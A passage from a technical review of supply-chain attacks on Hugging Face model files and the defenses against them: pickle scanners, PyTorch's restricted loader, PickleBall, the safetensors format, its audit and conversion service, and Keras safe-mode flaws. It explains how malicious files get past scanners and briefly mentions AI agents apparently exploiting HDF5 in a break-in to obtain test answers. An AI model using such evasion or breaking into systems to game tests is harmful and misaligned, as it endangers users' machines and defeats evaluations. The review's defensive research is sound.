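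| ReversingLabs, January 2025 | Put reverse shells in two models | Probably a test | No known victims |
| Rapid7, report updated July 2026 | Used pickle files to install a trojan | Remote control | No count of victims |
| halaali198, March 2026 | Put a reverse shell in a fake Qwen2 | Remote control | 108 downloads |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Took over servers and stole credentials | Answers to test exercises | Five customer datasets accessed |
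| Pluto Security, September–October 2026 | Put miners in fake Qwen2 models | Money | About $5,000 in cryptocurrency |
| JFrog, November 2026 | Put a password stealer in two fake models | Credentials | Only the attacker's own machine |
| GGUF models, November 2026 | Changed what models write | Getting users' machines to run a program | 2,428 downloads |

The attackers in these cases don't seem to have wanted wrong answers for their own sake. The GGUF attackers did change their models' output, but they used it to get malware running, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

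Some criminals use Hugging Face without uploading models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes someone who spread malware through a JavaScript package and used Hugging Face to host the malicious program and store the stolen data. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in December 2026 attackers posted thousands of pages on the two sites offering fake game cheats, which led to a program that steals personal information. These attackers seem to have wanted free hosting on a site with a good reputation.

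The record is therefore very lopsided, partly because of how people search. A tool that looks only for code will miss altered weights, however many models on the hub have them. None of the cases in the table came from a search for altered weights, so their absence from the table is almost no evidence that they are rare.

Malicious code is a fairer test of what attackers want, because code in a model file can either attack the computer or change the model, as Trail of Bits showed with Sleepy Pickle. Both kinds of code would often need the same few functions, such as the one that runs text as Python. Zhao and colleagues searched pickle files for a list of dangerous functions and, excluding getattr, found them only 78 times, few enough to check by hand. They describe no code that edited a model, though they could have missed some because their detailed rules were written with theft and remote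 control in mind. Still, the simplest reading is that people who can run code on a stranger's computer usually want control of the computer, which benefits them sooner than a subtly wrong model would.

This is weak evidence about attackers who start with the weights, because they have no foothold on the computer to exploit and may have quite different reasons for tampering.

### Tests, downloads and victims

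Models that researchers upload as tests are often hard to tell from those uploaded by criminals. The ten reverse-shell models that Zhao and colleagues traced to one account were labeled "for research use" and carried a warning against downloading them. But they connected to real addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, which a harmless test would not need to do, and anyone who loaded one would have given a stranger control of their machine. The Trail of Bits upload described earlier, which swapped one model for another, was a test by a known company in its own test repository. The Pluto case is the clearest crime of the group because the attacker made money from it.

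Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. Ant Group's mirror copied hundreds of thousands of repositories, including malicious ones, but copying a file does not run it. The most popular fake Qwen2 had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but its code ran only for users who had turned on trust_remote_code. Pluto's researchers warn against equating downloads with infected servers. They estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. They also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

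Attackers can also inflate the figures to make a repository look popular. Claw Times, a news site, cites a HiddenLayer report on a fake OpenAI repository that showed 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer thought this number might be artificial because most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated. The count for the GGUF models is misleading for another reason, since about four fifths of it comes from two models that got a working trigger only the day before.

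A low download count is not always reassuring. The second fake model in the JFrog case searched for folders and settings that pointed to one particular model-serving platform. An attacker with a target like that needs only one download by the right server, which may hold the passwords and keys to many other systems.

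## Scanning pickle files and limiting what they may load

People who keep using pickle have two main defenses. A scanner reads a file without running it and checks the callables it names, usually against a list of forbidden ones. A restricted loader runs the file but lets it use only callables from an approved list. The scanner will pass a file that uses a dangerous function missing from the forbidden list, and the loader will refuse a good model that needs a harmless function missing from the approved list.

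### One harmless callable and one dangerous one

OrderedDict and os.system both come with Python. OrderedDict makes a dictionary that keeps its entries in order, and PyTorch normally stores a model's weights in one. The function os.system runs an operating system command, which is never necessary for loading weights.

Suppose someone uploads a pickle file that references both OrderedDict and os.system. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site's scanner uses a disassembler included with Python to list the file's instructions, and collects the names of the callables without importing or running them. The site displays these names beside the file and highlights suspicious ones, so it would list OrderedDict normally and highlight os.system. The highlighting is only a warning, and users can still load the file.

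PyTorch's restricted loading mode, weights_only, uses its own pickle interpreter, which checks each name a file tries to import against a list of allowed names. OrderedDict is on the default list in PyTorch's *weights only unpickler*, so the interpreter can create the dictionary. If the file tries to import os.system, which is not on the list, loading stops with an error that names the function, before any command runs.

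Some callables, such as getattr, are harder to classify. It accounted for thousands of harmless hits in the search by Zhao and colleagues. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) note in *SafePickle* that getattr is useful to attackers but also appears in the training_args.bin files that the Transformers library saves automatically. A scanner that forbids getattr raises a false alarm for every such file, but one that permits it may miss an attack.

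### Why forbidden lists are incomplete

A complete list of dangerous functions would have to cover virtually every Python library, which Trail of Bits considers impossible in practice. Hugging Face calls its own scan "not 100% foolproof". It does not audit Python packages and maintains its lists on a best-effort basis.

Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, on 84 malicious pickle models, and it missed nine. Five of these used callables not on the scanner's list. Three fetched further content while loading, which a tool that only reads the file can't detect. The ninth had its code where ordinary loading would not reach it either, so that miss matters less. The researchers had built two of the 84 themselves to get past scanners, which probably accounts for two of the misses.

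A tool that watches a file run still needs a good list of what to flag. ModelTracer, another tool in the same test, loads the model and records what it does. It missed 40 of the 84 because it raises an alarm for only four kinds of request to the operating system and ignores file reads and writes. It also has to run the malicious file to examine it.

In 2025, Trail of Bits gave its tool Fickling a list of approved callables and had it flag everything else. An approved callable must not be able to run code, read or change parts of an object, import anything or start another round of deserialization. The company looked through 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them used the same few callables, so the list could be short. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

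Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *DITTO*, where Fickling flagged nearly all of the 706 benign models they tested. The choice of files probably explains much of the difference. Trail of Bits took its clean files from public Hugging Face repositories, the same kind of source it had used to write the list. Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of the 706 models, so unusual files may be overrepresented. It had labeled the other 21 unsafe, but Qin and colleagues counted them as benign.

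Hugging Face's own scanner, picklescan, which combines forbidden and approved lists, wrongly flagged 177 of the same 706 models (25.1%). That rate is probably too high for ordinary files, but the labels on the site are not very informative either. Qin and colleagues looked up 8,859 files from popular recent repositories that had a scan result. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. If a third of files carry a caution and the few "unsafe" ones turn out to be harmless, users will learn to ignore both labels.

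### When the scanner and the loader disagree

Even with a perfect list, a scanner has to predict what the loader will do with a file, and pickle has no official specification that defines this behavior. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PickleFuzzer*, point out that Python itself includes three programs for reading the format. Two of them load files (one written in Python and a faster one in C), and the third is the disassembler that picklescan and ModelScan both depend on. If the disassembler fails on a file that the loaders accept, the scanner may not flag a file that will run.

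Applegate and Kellas looked for such differences automatically. Their tool generates random but valid pickle programs, gives each one to all three readers, and compares the errors and what each reader has in memory at the end. It found 14 differences, four of which could help a malicious file get past scanners like those on Hugging Face. The researchers reported all 14 to the Python Software Foundation, and six fixes were out by the time they published. Random testing can't prove that no differences remain.

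A scanner and a loader can also process a file in different orders. Karlo Zanki, who analyzed the two malicious models that ReversingLabs found in January 2025, told CyberScoop that Picklescan first checked that a file was valid and only then scanned it, whereas the loader carries out each instruction as it reads it. The loader may therefore run part of a file before it finds an error.

A scanner also has to find the pickle program first, since PyTorch and other libraries wrap it in various kinds of archive. Qin and colleagues collected malicious files that exploited differences at this stage, and picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling could not scan any of them. Such a failure is tolerable if the user treats it as a warning, but dangerous if the software treats it as a pass.

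Scanners also have ordinary bugs. In December 2025 the software company JFrog described three vulnerabilities in picklescan (CVE-2025-10155, CVE-2025-10156 and CVE-2025-10157), each of which could let a malicious model through. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) rates them 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and SC Media gives 0.0.31 as the version to update to. An organization that runs its own copy of picklescan has to install such updates itself and rescan files that passed an older version.

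### Scanners that look beyond names

Ohayon and colleagues built SafePickle to detect malicious pickle files without checking the callables they name against a list. It calculates what percentage of a file's instructions are of each type, and a classifier trained on labeled examples uses those percentages to predict whether the file is malicious. The researchers took the examples from Hugging Face and labeled them by hand, 648 as benign and 79 as malicious.

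The best version, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test set and passed 96.9% of the benign ones. Those percentages fit a test with only 16 malicious files, of which it caught 14, so one file would have moved the detection rate by about six points. The researchers also tested it on the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. It caught 93.0% of the malicious ones but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones, so it isn't ready for general use.

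SafePickle detected all nine files that the team rebuilt from earlier research on evading scanners, while the established tools failed on most of them. The team has not tested it against attackers who adjust the mix of instructions to fool the classifier, and lists that test as future work.

The comparison with other scanners is less reliable. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every benign file in both collections. Kellas and colleagues had found that it flagged only 16 of 252 benign files in a set nearly identical to the second collection. The two teams used different versions of ModelScan and may have interpreted its output differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, SafePickle's large lead over ModelScan is weak evidence that it is the better scanner.

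DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines how a file uses each callable. It emulates the pickle machine without running anything dangerous, picks out the steps that matter for security, and checks whether they make sense as part of rebuilding a model. It could therefore accept getattr in an image-recognition model that needs it and still flag the same function elsewhere. In a test on 959 benign and 92 malicious models, it flagged all of the malicious models and 0.7% of the benign ones. This is the best published result, but the team also assembled the test, partly from attacks it had discovered.

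On a large hub, even a false-positive rate of 0.7% produces many false alarms that someone has to check or ignore. If pickle files are malicious at about the rate that Zhao and colleagues found for repositories, one in 7,800, DITTO would raise about 55 false alarms for each malicious file, and SafePickle would raise about 240 even at its lower false-positive rate.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

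PyTorch added the `weights_only` option in version 1.13, in late 2022. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, which introduced it, allowed simple values such as numbers and text, lists and dictionaries of them, and several tensor types. The option was off by default. PyTorch warned users from version 2.4 that the default would change, and turned the option on by default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

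A PyTorch developer explained the change on the project's forum and cited a recent case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had put malicious code into model checkpoints to attack training on a large cluster (mikaylagawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*). Checkpoints are copies of a model that a team saves during training and reloads later, so a team's own files can be dangerous too.

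Files that hold only a dictionary of ordinary tensors load as before under the new default. Files that store a whole model object now fail, and so do many that contain arrays from the numerical library NumPy. The error message, which PyTorch reproduces in its documentation, gives users the option to approve the blocked callable or turn the restriction off. They should do either only if they trust the file. Turning the restriction off is much less work, so people in a hurry will probably do that. An administrator can prevent this with a setting that forces the restricted mode even where a program has switched it off.

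Kellas and colleagues used the callables they had listed with Fickling to measure how often the problem arises. In 219 of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they could analyze (15.4%), at least one model used a callable that weights_only does not allow by default. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The blocked models used just 36 disallowed callables, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A repository was counted if it had even one blocked file, so some of the 219 may have had other models that loaded normally.

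Users don't always know that the restriction is off. One affected model, which finds names in English text and has been downloaded more than a million times, relies on a library called flair. Flair's loading function disables weights_only because its models would not load otherwise. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of this model's callables as suspicious, but that warning doesn't protect the user. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by reading its instructions and then the library's source code, which hardly any of its users will have done.

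The restricted loader has also had security flaws. The security researcher Ji'an Zhou discovered that a malicious file could run commands even with weights_only turned on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch versions up to and including 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it almost three months before the public record appeared in April 2025. The flaw did the most harm to careful users of older versions, who had turned the option on because PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe, as Zhou's report (reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*) points out.

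Zhou was also credited with finding a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, made public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader did not properly check some instructions and sizes, so a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists all versions up to 2.9.1 as affected, and version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. A shorter list of approved callables would not necessarily have helped, because the mistake was in how the loader handled the file. Old versions also stay in use for a long time. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable.

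PyTorch no longer promises that loading a file with weights_only is completely safe. Its documentation warns that memory corruption might still be possible and that a file can still make the program crash or hang. The project's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment. The restricted loader is still a large improvement on unrestricted pickle, because an attacker now has to find a bug in the loader instead of just naming a function.

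### Deriving the approved list from a library's code

The weights_only option uses one default list of allowed callables for every library, so it rejects models from libraries with their own classes. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to write a separate list for each library. A harmless pickle file needs callables only to rebuild the model object and its parts, which the library's source code defines, so the list can exclude all other callables.

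PickleBall starts from the class of model that the user expects to load and produces two lists, one of callables that a file may import and a shorter one of callables that it may also run. It puts the model class in a queue and handles each class in the queue as follows:

1. If the class specifies its own function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall adds that function to both lists. It then puts the types of the function's arguments in the queue.
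2. If the class has no such function, PickleBall adds the class itself to the import list. It then queues the class's subclasses and the types of all its attributes.

The analysis ends when the queue is empty. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny library whose Model class has one attribute, a Tensor. Model has no rebuilding function, so PickleBall would allow files to import Model and would then analyze Tensor. Tensor has a rebuilding function that reads weights from a named file, and PickleBall would add that function to both lists. The function's only argument is a string, so the analysis would stop there. Because the analysis never reached os.system, a model file that named it would fail to load.

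Python makes this harder in real libraries because a program can attach attributes to an object at any time, and these may not appear in the source code. Some libraries, for instance, add notes about the training run to a finished model. PickleBall handles this by replacing any callable that is not on the import list with an inert placeholder. Loading continues, and an error occurs only if something later tries to use the placeholder.

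The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on the 84 malicious ones. A benign model passed only if it loaded and gave the same output on a test input as it did with ordinary pickle. The table compares PickleBall with the other tools tested.

| Tool | Malicious models caught or blocked, of 84 | Benign models wrongly flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
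| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 201 benign models, or 79.8%, against 157 for weights_only. The whole improvement came from four libraries whose models weights_only could not load. PickleBall loaded 46 of their 95 models, including 17 of 18 for flair. It loaded only 19 of 63 for two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO, mostly because those models refer to the same classes by inconsistent names. For the other 12 libraries, PickleBall had no advantage and failed on two models that weights_only could load.

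Writing the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes. Loading took 2.6% longer on average than with the version of pickle written in Python. Programs normally use the faster C version, so the slowdown in practice could be larger.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but this was a fairly easy test, because those files called functions that no legitimate model needs and weights_only blocked them all too. A harder test would be an attacker who knows the lists and uses only approved callables to do damage. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but don't rule one out, and the lists leave some room for it. For one speech library, PickleBall allowed 767 callables, although the models used only three. The separate, shorter list of callables that a file may run matters because it contained only 61 of those 767.

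PickleBall is also not fully automatic yet. The researchers had to change up to about 100 lines of source code in each of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis software could process them. Ohayon and colleagues object that the setup is complicated and that every library update requires new lists. They also object that an attacker who had tampered with the library's code could get a malicious function approved, because PickleBall treats that code as trustworthy. This last objection is weak, because anyone who loads the model has to run the library anyway, so such an attacker would not need the model file.

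Neither PickleBall nor weights_only examines the numbers in the tensors, so a file with altered weights would load without an error. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude such changes from PickleBall's scope.

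## Safetensors: a format that holds only data

Scanners and restricted loaders try to control which functions a pickle file can call. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to make that control unnecessary when loading weights, since the format has no field for naming a function to call.

### One file, byte by byte

According to the format's documentation, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of every file give the length of a header. The header comes next and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in JSON, a common text notation for structured data. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

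The table shows a file with a single 2×2 tensor called "test". The file is based on a test in docs.rs' copy of the library's source code, *safetensors/tensor.rs*, with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in place of the test's four zeros.

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60, then seven zeros | The header is 60 bytes long |
| 8–67 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | "test" is a 2×2 tensor of 32-bit whole numbers, stored in the first 16 bytes after the header |
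| 68–71 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Top left: 1 |
| 72–75 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | Top right: 2 |
| 76–79 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | Bottom left: 3 |
| 80–83 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | Bottom right: 4 |

The library loads the file like this:

1. It reads the first eight bytes and gets 60. If the number were over 100,000,000, it would stop here.
2. It reads the next 60 bytes as JSON and stops if they aren't valid.
3. It puts the tensors in order of position. The first has to start at 0, and each of the others has to start exactly where the one before it ends.
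4. It works out each tensor's size from its shape and type. Four numbers of 32 bits take up 16 bytes, which matches the positions 0 to 16.
5. It adds up the parts. The file should be 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes long, and any other length is an error.

The program can then use bytes 68 to 83 as a tensor. The library never looks up or runs a function because of something in the file. A pickle file has to name the PyTorch function that builds each tensor, whereas a safetensors header only specifies a number type from a list of 20 built into the library.

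Files for large models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from the header of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The entry describes a tensor of 768 32-bit numbers that runs from position 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. That is 3,072 bytes, or four per number.

Some of the checks protect the computer's memory. The header limit of about 100 MB prevents an attacker from tying up a program with enormous JSON. The rule about positions stops a small file from describing many large tensors that share the same bytes, which could take up far more memory than the file's size suggests. The header also has no field for the path of another file, unlike HDF5, which OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face.

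### Changing one number

If someone changes byte 80 from 4 to 5, the bottom right number becomes 5, but the header is the same and the file is still 84 bytes long. All five steps succeed, and the program gets the altered tensor without a warning.

The library never checks the numbers themselves. It even accepts infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an impossible calculation), which should not appear in a finished model's weights. A stricter library could reject those values, but it couldn't detect that byte 80 should be 4. A checksum in the header wouldn't protect against a deliberate change either, because whoever edits the number can also edit the checksum.

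The header can also carry free text under the key `__metadata__`. Anyone could put the developer's name there, so it doesn't prove who made the file. Hugging Face's website shows users some of what is in a header, and a program can fetch the header alone to check that a file has the expected tensors without downloading gigabytes of weights. This check would not distinguish the original file from the one with the altered byte.

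In the safetensors documentation's comparison of formats, "safe" means only that someone can use a randomly downloaded file and expect it not to run arbitrary code.

### What the auditors found in 2023

Hugging Face wanted an outside audit of safetensors before making it the default in its own software. It commissioned one from Trail of Bits, jointly with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report ten findings, none of high severity, in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*.

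Two consultants did the review from March 20 to 24, 2023, a total of two person-weeks according to the report. They read the code, ran automated tools on it and wrote tests that saved random tensors and loaded them again. That is little time for a security review, but the library was small, at about 400 lines according to its documentation, compared with 210,000 for HDF5. The main source file has since grown to nearly 900 lines, excluding tests.

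| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response by April 26, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The library did not compare tensor positions with the length of the file | Medium | Made the library refuse files with extra data |
| An enormous shape could overflow the size calculation and give a wrong result | Medium | Added a check |
| Too few tests used malicious files | Medium | Added tests and checks |
| Reading part of a tensor did not check the requested range | Low | Added a check |
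| Different JSON readers could interpret one header differently | Low | Improved the documentation |
| An installation could include old Python packages with known flaws | Low | Specified versions |
| The library accepted tensors with no numbers in them | Informational | Made a fix, then withdrew it because PyTorch produces such tensors |
| Saving could crash on malformed metadata | Informational | Removed the cause |
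| The library accepted infinity and NaN | Informational | Documented it |
| The script for converting pickle files could run an attacker's code | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation prompt |

The main risk from the flaws in the loading code was that they could crash a program. The library is written in Rust, a language that stops a program when it tries to read past the end of its data, and Dahlgren and colleagues gave the library the top rating for memory safety. They rated its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak. Its tests covered over 87% of the lines of code but few of the paths that a malicious file would trigger, even though the library is meant to open files from untrusted sources.

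Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. For three of those, Hugging Face only changed the documentation or added a warning. This was reasonable for the JSON finding, because the library already rejected the headers in question, but it was a much weaker response to the problem with the conversion script.

### One file, two models

The most interesting finding was that anyone could append data to a safetensors file and it would still load normally. The library checked that the tensors followed one another without gaps, but not that the file ended where the last tensor did.

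Some other formats, including ZIP, allow unrelated data in front of their own, and the newer Keras format is a kind of ZIP archive. By appending a Keras model to a safetensors model, an attacker could make a polyglot, a single file that is valid in both formats. The model a program loads would then depend on which format it expects. Dahlgren and colleagues made working examples with four formats and hid them in the audit report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

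With such a file, one team could test a harmless model while another team used a backdoored one. Comparing digests wouldn't help, because both teams would have the same file. Hugging Face fixed this with the check in step 5 above. The library's tests now include the 2×2 file with bogus text at the end, which the library must reject.

Two programs can also read a file differently when both treat it as safetensors. The JSON standard doesn't define how to handle a header that lists the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects the file. Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry without a warning, and a popular JSON reader for Go keeps the first. Independent safetensors programs built on those two readers could load different tensors from the same file. The safetensors documentation now forbids repeated names but adds that some readers may not follow the rule.

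Trail of Bits also recommended larger changes: replacing JSON with a custom binary layout, and starting every file with a version number and a fixed signature that programs could use to recognize the format. The current format includes none of these, and by 2023 they would have been awkward to add because people were already sharing models in the existing layout.

The library still doesn't fully match its documentation, which says that a header must begin with an opening brace. In the copy of the code on docs.rs, from version 0.6 or later, that check is switched off. A note beside it says to add the check in version 0.4.0, which came out in October 2023 according to the release list of Patry, Georges and De Kok, who maintain the library's Python package. The mismatch is fairly harmless, since a stricter program would refuse the file rather than load a different model from it.

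### Converting old models

Most models were in pickle format when safetensors appeared, so somebody had to convert them. A converter loads the pickle file, takes out the tensors and saves them in the new format. If it loads the file without restrictions, any code in the file runs on the computer doing the conversion.

The conversion script that came with safetensors did this. Dahlgren and colleagues couldn't rate the severity because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own site. They recommended adding a warning in the short term, and later either removing the script or turning on PyTorch's restricted mode, weights_only. Hugging Face added the warning and a confirmation prompt.

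The public heard little about this. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is true of the library, but the article does not mention the script.

Hugging Face ran the script as part of a free conversion service. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including someone else's. The service downloaded the PyTorch file, converted it and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The request came from SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account.

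In 2024 HiddenLayer gave Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service a PyTorch file with added code. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reports that the code ran on the live service and connected to an outside server. The service compared the sizes of the old and new files before sending a pull request, but the added code ran before this check and could turn it off.

The bot's access token was stored where the code could read it. HiddenLayer says it did not take the token, but an attacker who did could have sent pull requests containing any model to any repository on the site under the bot's name.

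HiddenLayer also looked at whether an attacker could stay in the service and alter other people's models as they came through. It built an imitation of the service on Hugging Face's platform and replaced one of its functions. The replacement was still in place after the researchers reloaded the page. This suggests that the real service was vulnerable too, but it is weaker evidence than the test on the live service.

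A hijacked converter is an unusually good place to tamper with weights, because the altered file comes from an account that owners trust to make their models safer, and they expect it to differ from the old one. Each request described the new file as "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it", which would also have been true of a file with altered weights.

HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions from the bot, some of which Google and Microsoft had accepted. One of Google's image models had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, and the only pull request Google had accepted for it came from the bot. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model and reported no attacks on the service. But it could not rule out an earlier attack, and it advised owners to check whether their weights had changed.

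Hugging Face has since fixed the central problem by having the script load pickle files with weights_only on, as the auditors had recommended in 2023. The service was still running in March 2026, and its file list (Hugging Face, *convert*) shows that the script had last changed about two months earlier. An attacker would now need a flaw in the restricted mode that weights_only turns on. Researchers have found two serious ones, so the service also needs an up-to-date version of PyTorch.

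After saving, the script loads the new file and compares every tensor with the one it took from the pickle file. This catches errors in saving, but it would not catch a change made while the pickle file was loading, because both tensors would contain it.

The script still warns people who run it on their own computers that unpickling is unsafe, and suggests using the hosted service for files they don't trust. This is sensible advice for protecting the user's computer, but it sends the least trustworthy files to a shared service that writes to other people's repositories. According to the requests, the demo on a model's page will use the converted file even if the owner never accepts it.

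Hugging Face's software for running language models on servers had the same problem, because it automatically converted pickle files when a repository had no safetensors version. From version 2.0, the software does this only for users who have chosen to trust code from the repository, according to a log in the forum thread *LORA Adapated Deepseek R1 not working with inference endpoints*.

### How far the move has gone

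Safetensors files also load faster than ordinary PyTorch files, which gives people a reason to switch even if they don't think about security. According to the documentation, loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors and ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files. Much of the gain comes from the header, which lets each processor go straight to the tensors it needs.

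The best measurements come from Kellas and colleagues, who counted the formats in popular Hugging Face repositories ten times between January 2023 and March 2025. The number of such repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last count, 44.9% of them contained pickle files, and 21% contained only pickle. Over 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so pickle-only models aren't limited to old uploads that hobbyists have neglected.

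The 21% may be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Kellas and colleagues count 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the 16,661. They don't explain the difference, but the larger number may include repositories from earlier counts.

Downloads of pickle repositories were still rising, but about four fifths of those downloads (1.7 billion a month) were from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which makes the rise less alarming.

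This seems to be the latest such count. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) called safetensors the default format for distributing models on the hub, "used by tens of thousands of models". That would be a small share of the hub's models, but the phrase is probably not meant literally. Pickle's share has most likely fallen since March 2025, because PyTorch had only just begun to restrict pickle loading by default at that time. Old repositories will slow the decline, since their owners have little reason to delete files that still work.

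### Under the PyTorch Foundation

On April 8, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation now owns the trademark and code repository and governs the project. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day, and existing files and programs work as before.

The plan that matters most for security is to use safetensors inside PyTorch. Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch "may" use the format to save models. If PyTorch's save function wrote safetensors by default instead of pickle, people would stop making new pickle files by accident. The announcement gives no date and doesn't promise that the default will change.

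Such a change would be hard to apply to everything PyTorch saves. Users also save whole model objects and the state of unfinished training runs, which can include almost any kind of Python data, but safetensors can store only tensors and short pieces of text. PyTorch would have to keep pickle for the rest or find another way to store it.

The planned features, which include loading tensors directly onto graphics processors and better support for quantized weights, will add code that the 2023 auditors never saw. The library had already reached version 0.8.0 by June 2026, and it now handles numbers smaller than one byte, which need extra checks because they don't always fill a whole number of bytes.

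A safetensors file doesn't contain the model's architecture, which may still come from files that can run code. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) therefore overstates what the format can do when it says that the project's move to the PyTorch Foundation minimizes security risks "associated with model architectures and execution".

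## Computation graphs, custom layers and repository code

To run a model, software must apply the right operations to its weights in the right order. A model package can include these operations as a computation graph, as Python code inside a Keras file, or as Python files in the repository. When it does, anyone who can edit the package can change how the model computes its answers without altering its weights.

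### Python inside a Keras file

Keras, a library closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, builds models from layers. A developer who needs something the standard layers don't do can write a short Python function and wrap it in a Lambda layer. Keras saves the function with the model, so everyone who loads the model gets the function too. The malicious Keras models found in the 2024 search of Hugging Face all used Lambda layers.

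CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that an attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute it. Google objected that this was not a vulnerability, because it already told users in TensorFlow's security policy that models are practically programs. CERT/CC assigned a CVE number anyway, to prompt people to update. It doubted that everyone downloading models from hubs had understood the policy. A newcomer could easily assume that a model opened with a trusted library runs only that library's code, and only to make a prediction.

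Keras 2.13, the update that CERT/CC recommended, has a safe mode that is on by default and blocks any .keras file containing a Lambda layer. The rest of the file describes the architecture in plain-text JSON, which lists the layers Keras should build and their settings, so the file's author still determines which parts of the library run. This control is much narrower than what pickle allows, but several of the later flaws came from it.

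### Gaps in safe mode

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading features that their makers advertised as secure. All six allowed arbitrary code execution, and they included the first flaws in Keras's safe mode to get CVE numbers.

Fixing such flaws one at a time has not worked well. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes a bypass of the fix for an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-1550. Even with safe mode on, an attacker could exploit functionality built into Keras by supplying crafted arguments. Banning Lambda layers does not prevent this, because the file contains no code of its own.

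Another gap involved the older .h5 format. Keras's documentation said that safe mode applied only to the newer .keras format, and CERT/CC had pointed out in April 2024 that the check did not cover .h5 files. Yet the loading function accepted the safe mode setting for .h5 files and ignored it without a warning. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) recorded this as a vulnerability 17 months after CERT/CC's note, with a fix in version 3.11.3. The person who reported it had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they expected to happen, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

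Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security terms and claims in documentation strongly affected how safe they felt. The name "safe mode" could therefore mislead people, because the setting covered only one file format and one type of layer.

Two more flaws followed in 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), one type of Keras layer could load a TensorFlow SavedModel from outside the .keras file even in safe mode. SavedModel has no equivalent of safe mode, so an attacker could use one to run code. The code ran when the model computed an answer, not when it loaded, so a test that only loaded the file would not have detected it.

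The other flaw was a mistaken default. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) explains that Keras 3.14.0 treated safe mode as off in some situations where nobody had set it, and so allowed Lambda layers. The affected functions include one that rebuilds a layer from its description and one that copies a model. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists all 3.x versions before 3.15.0 as affected.

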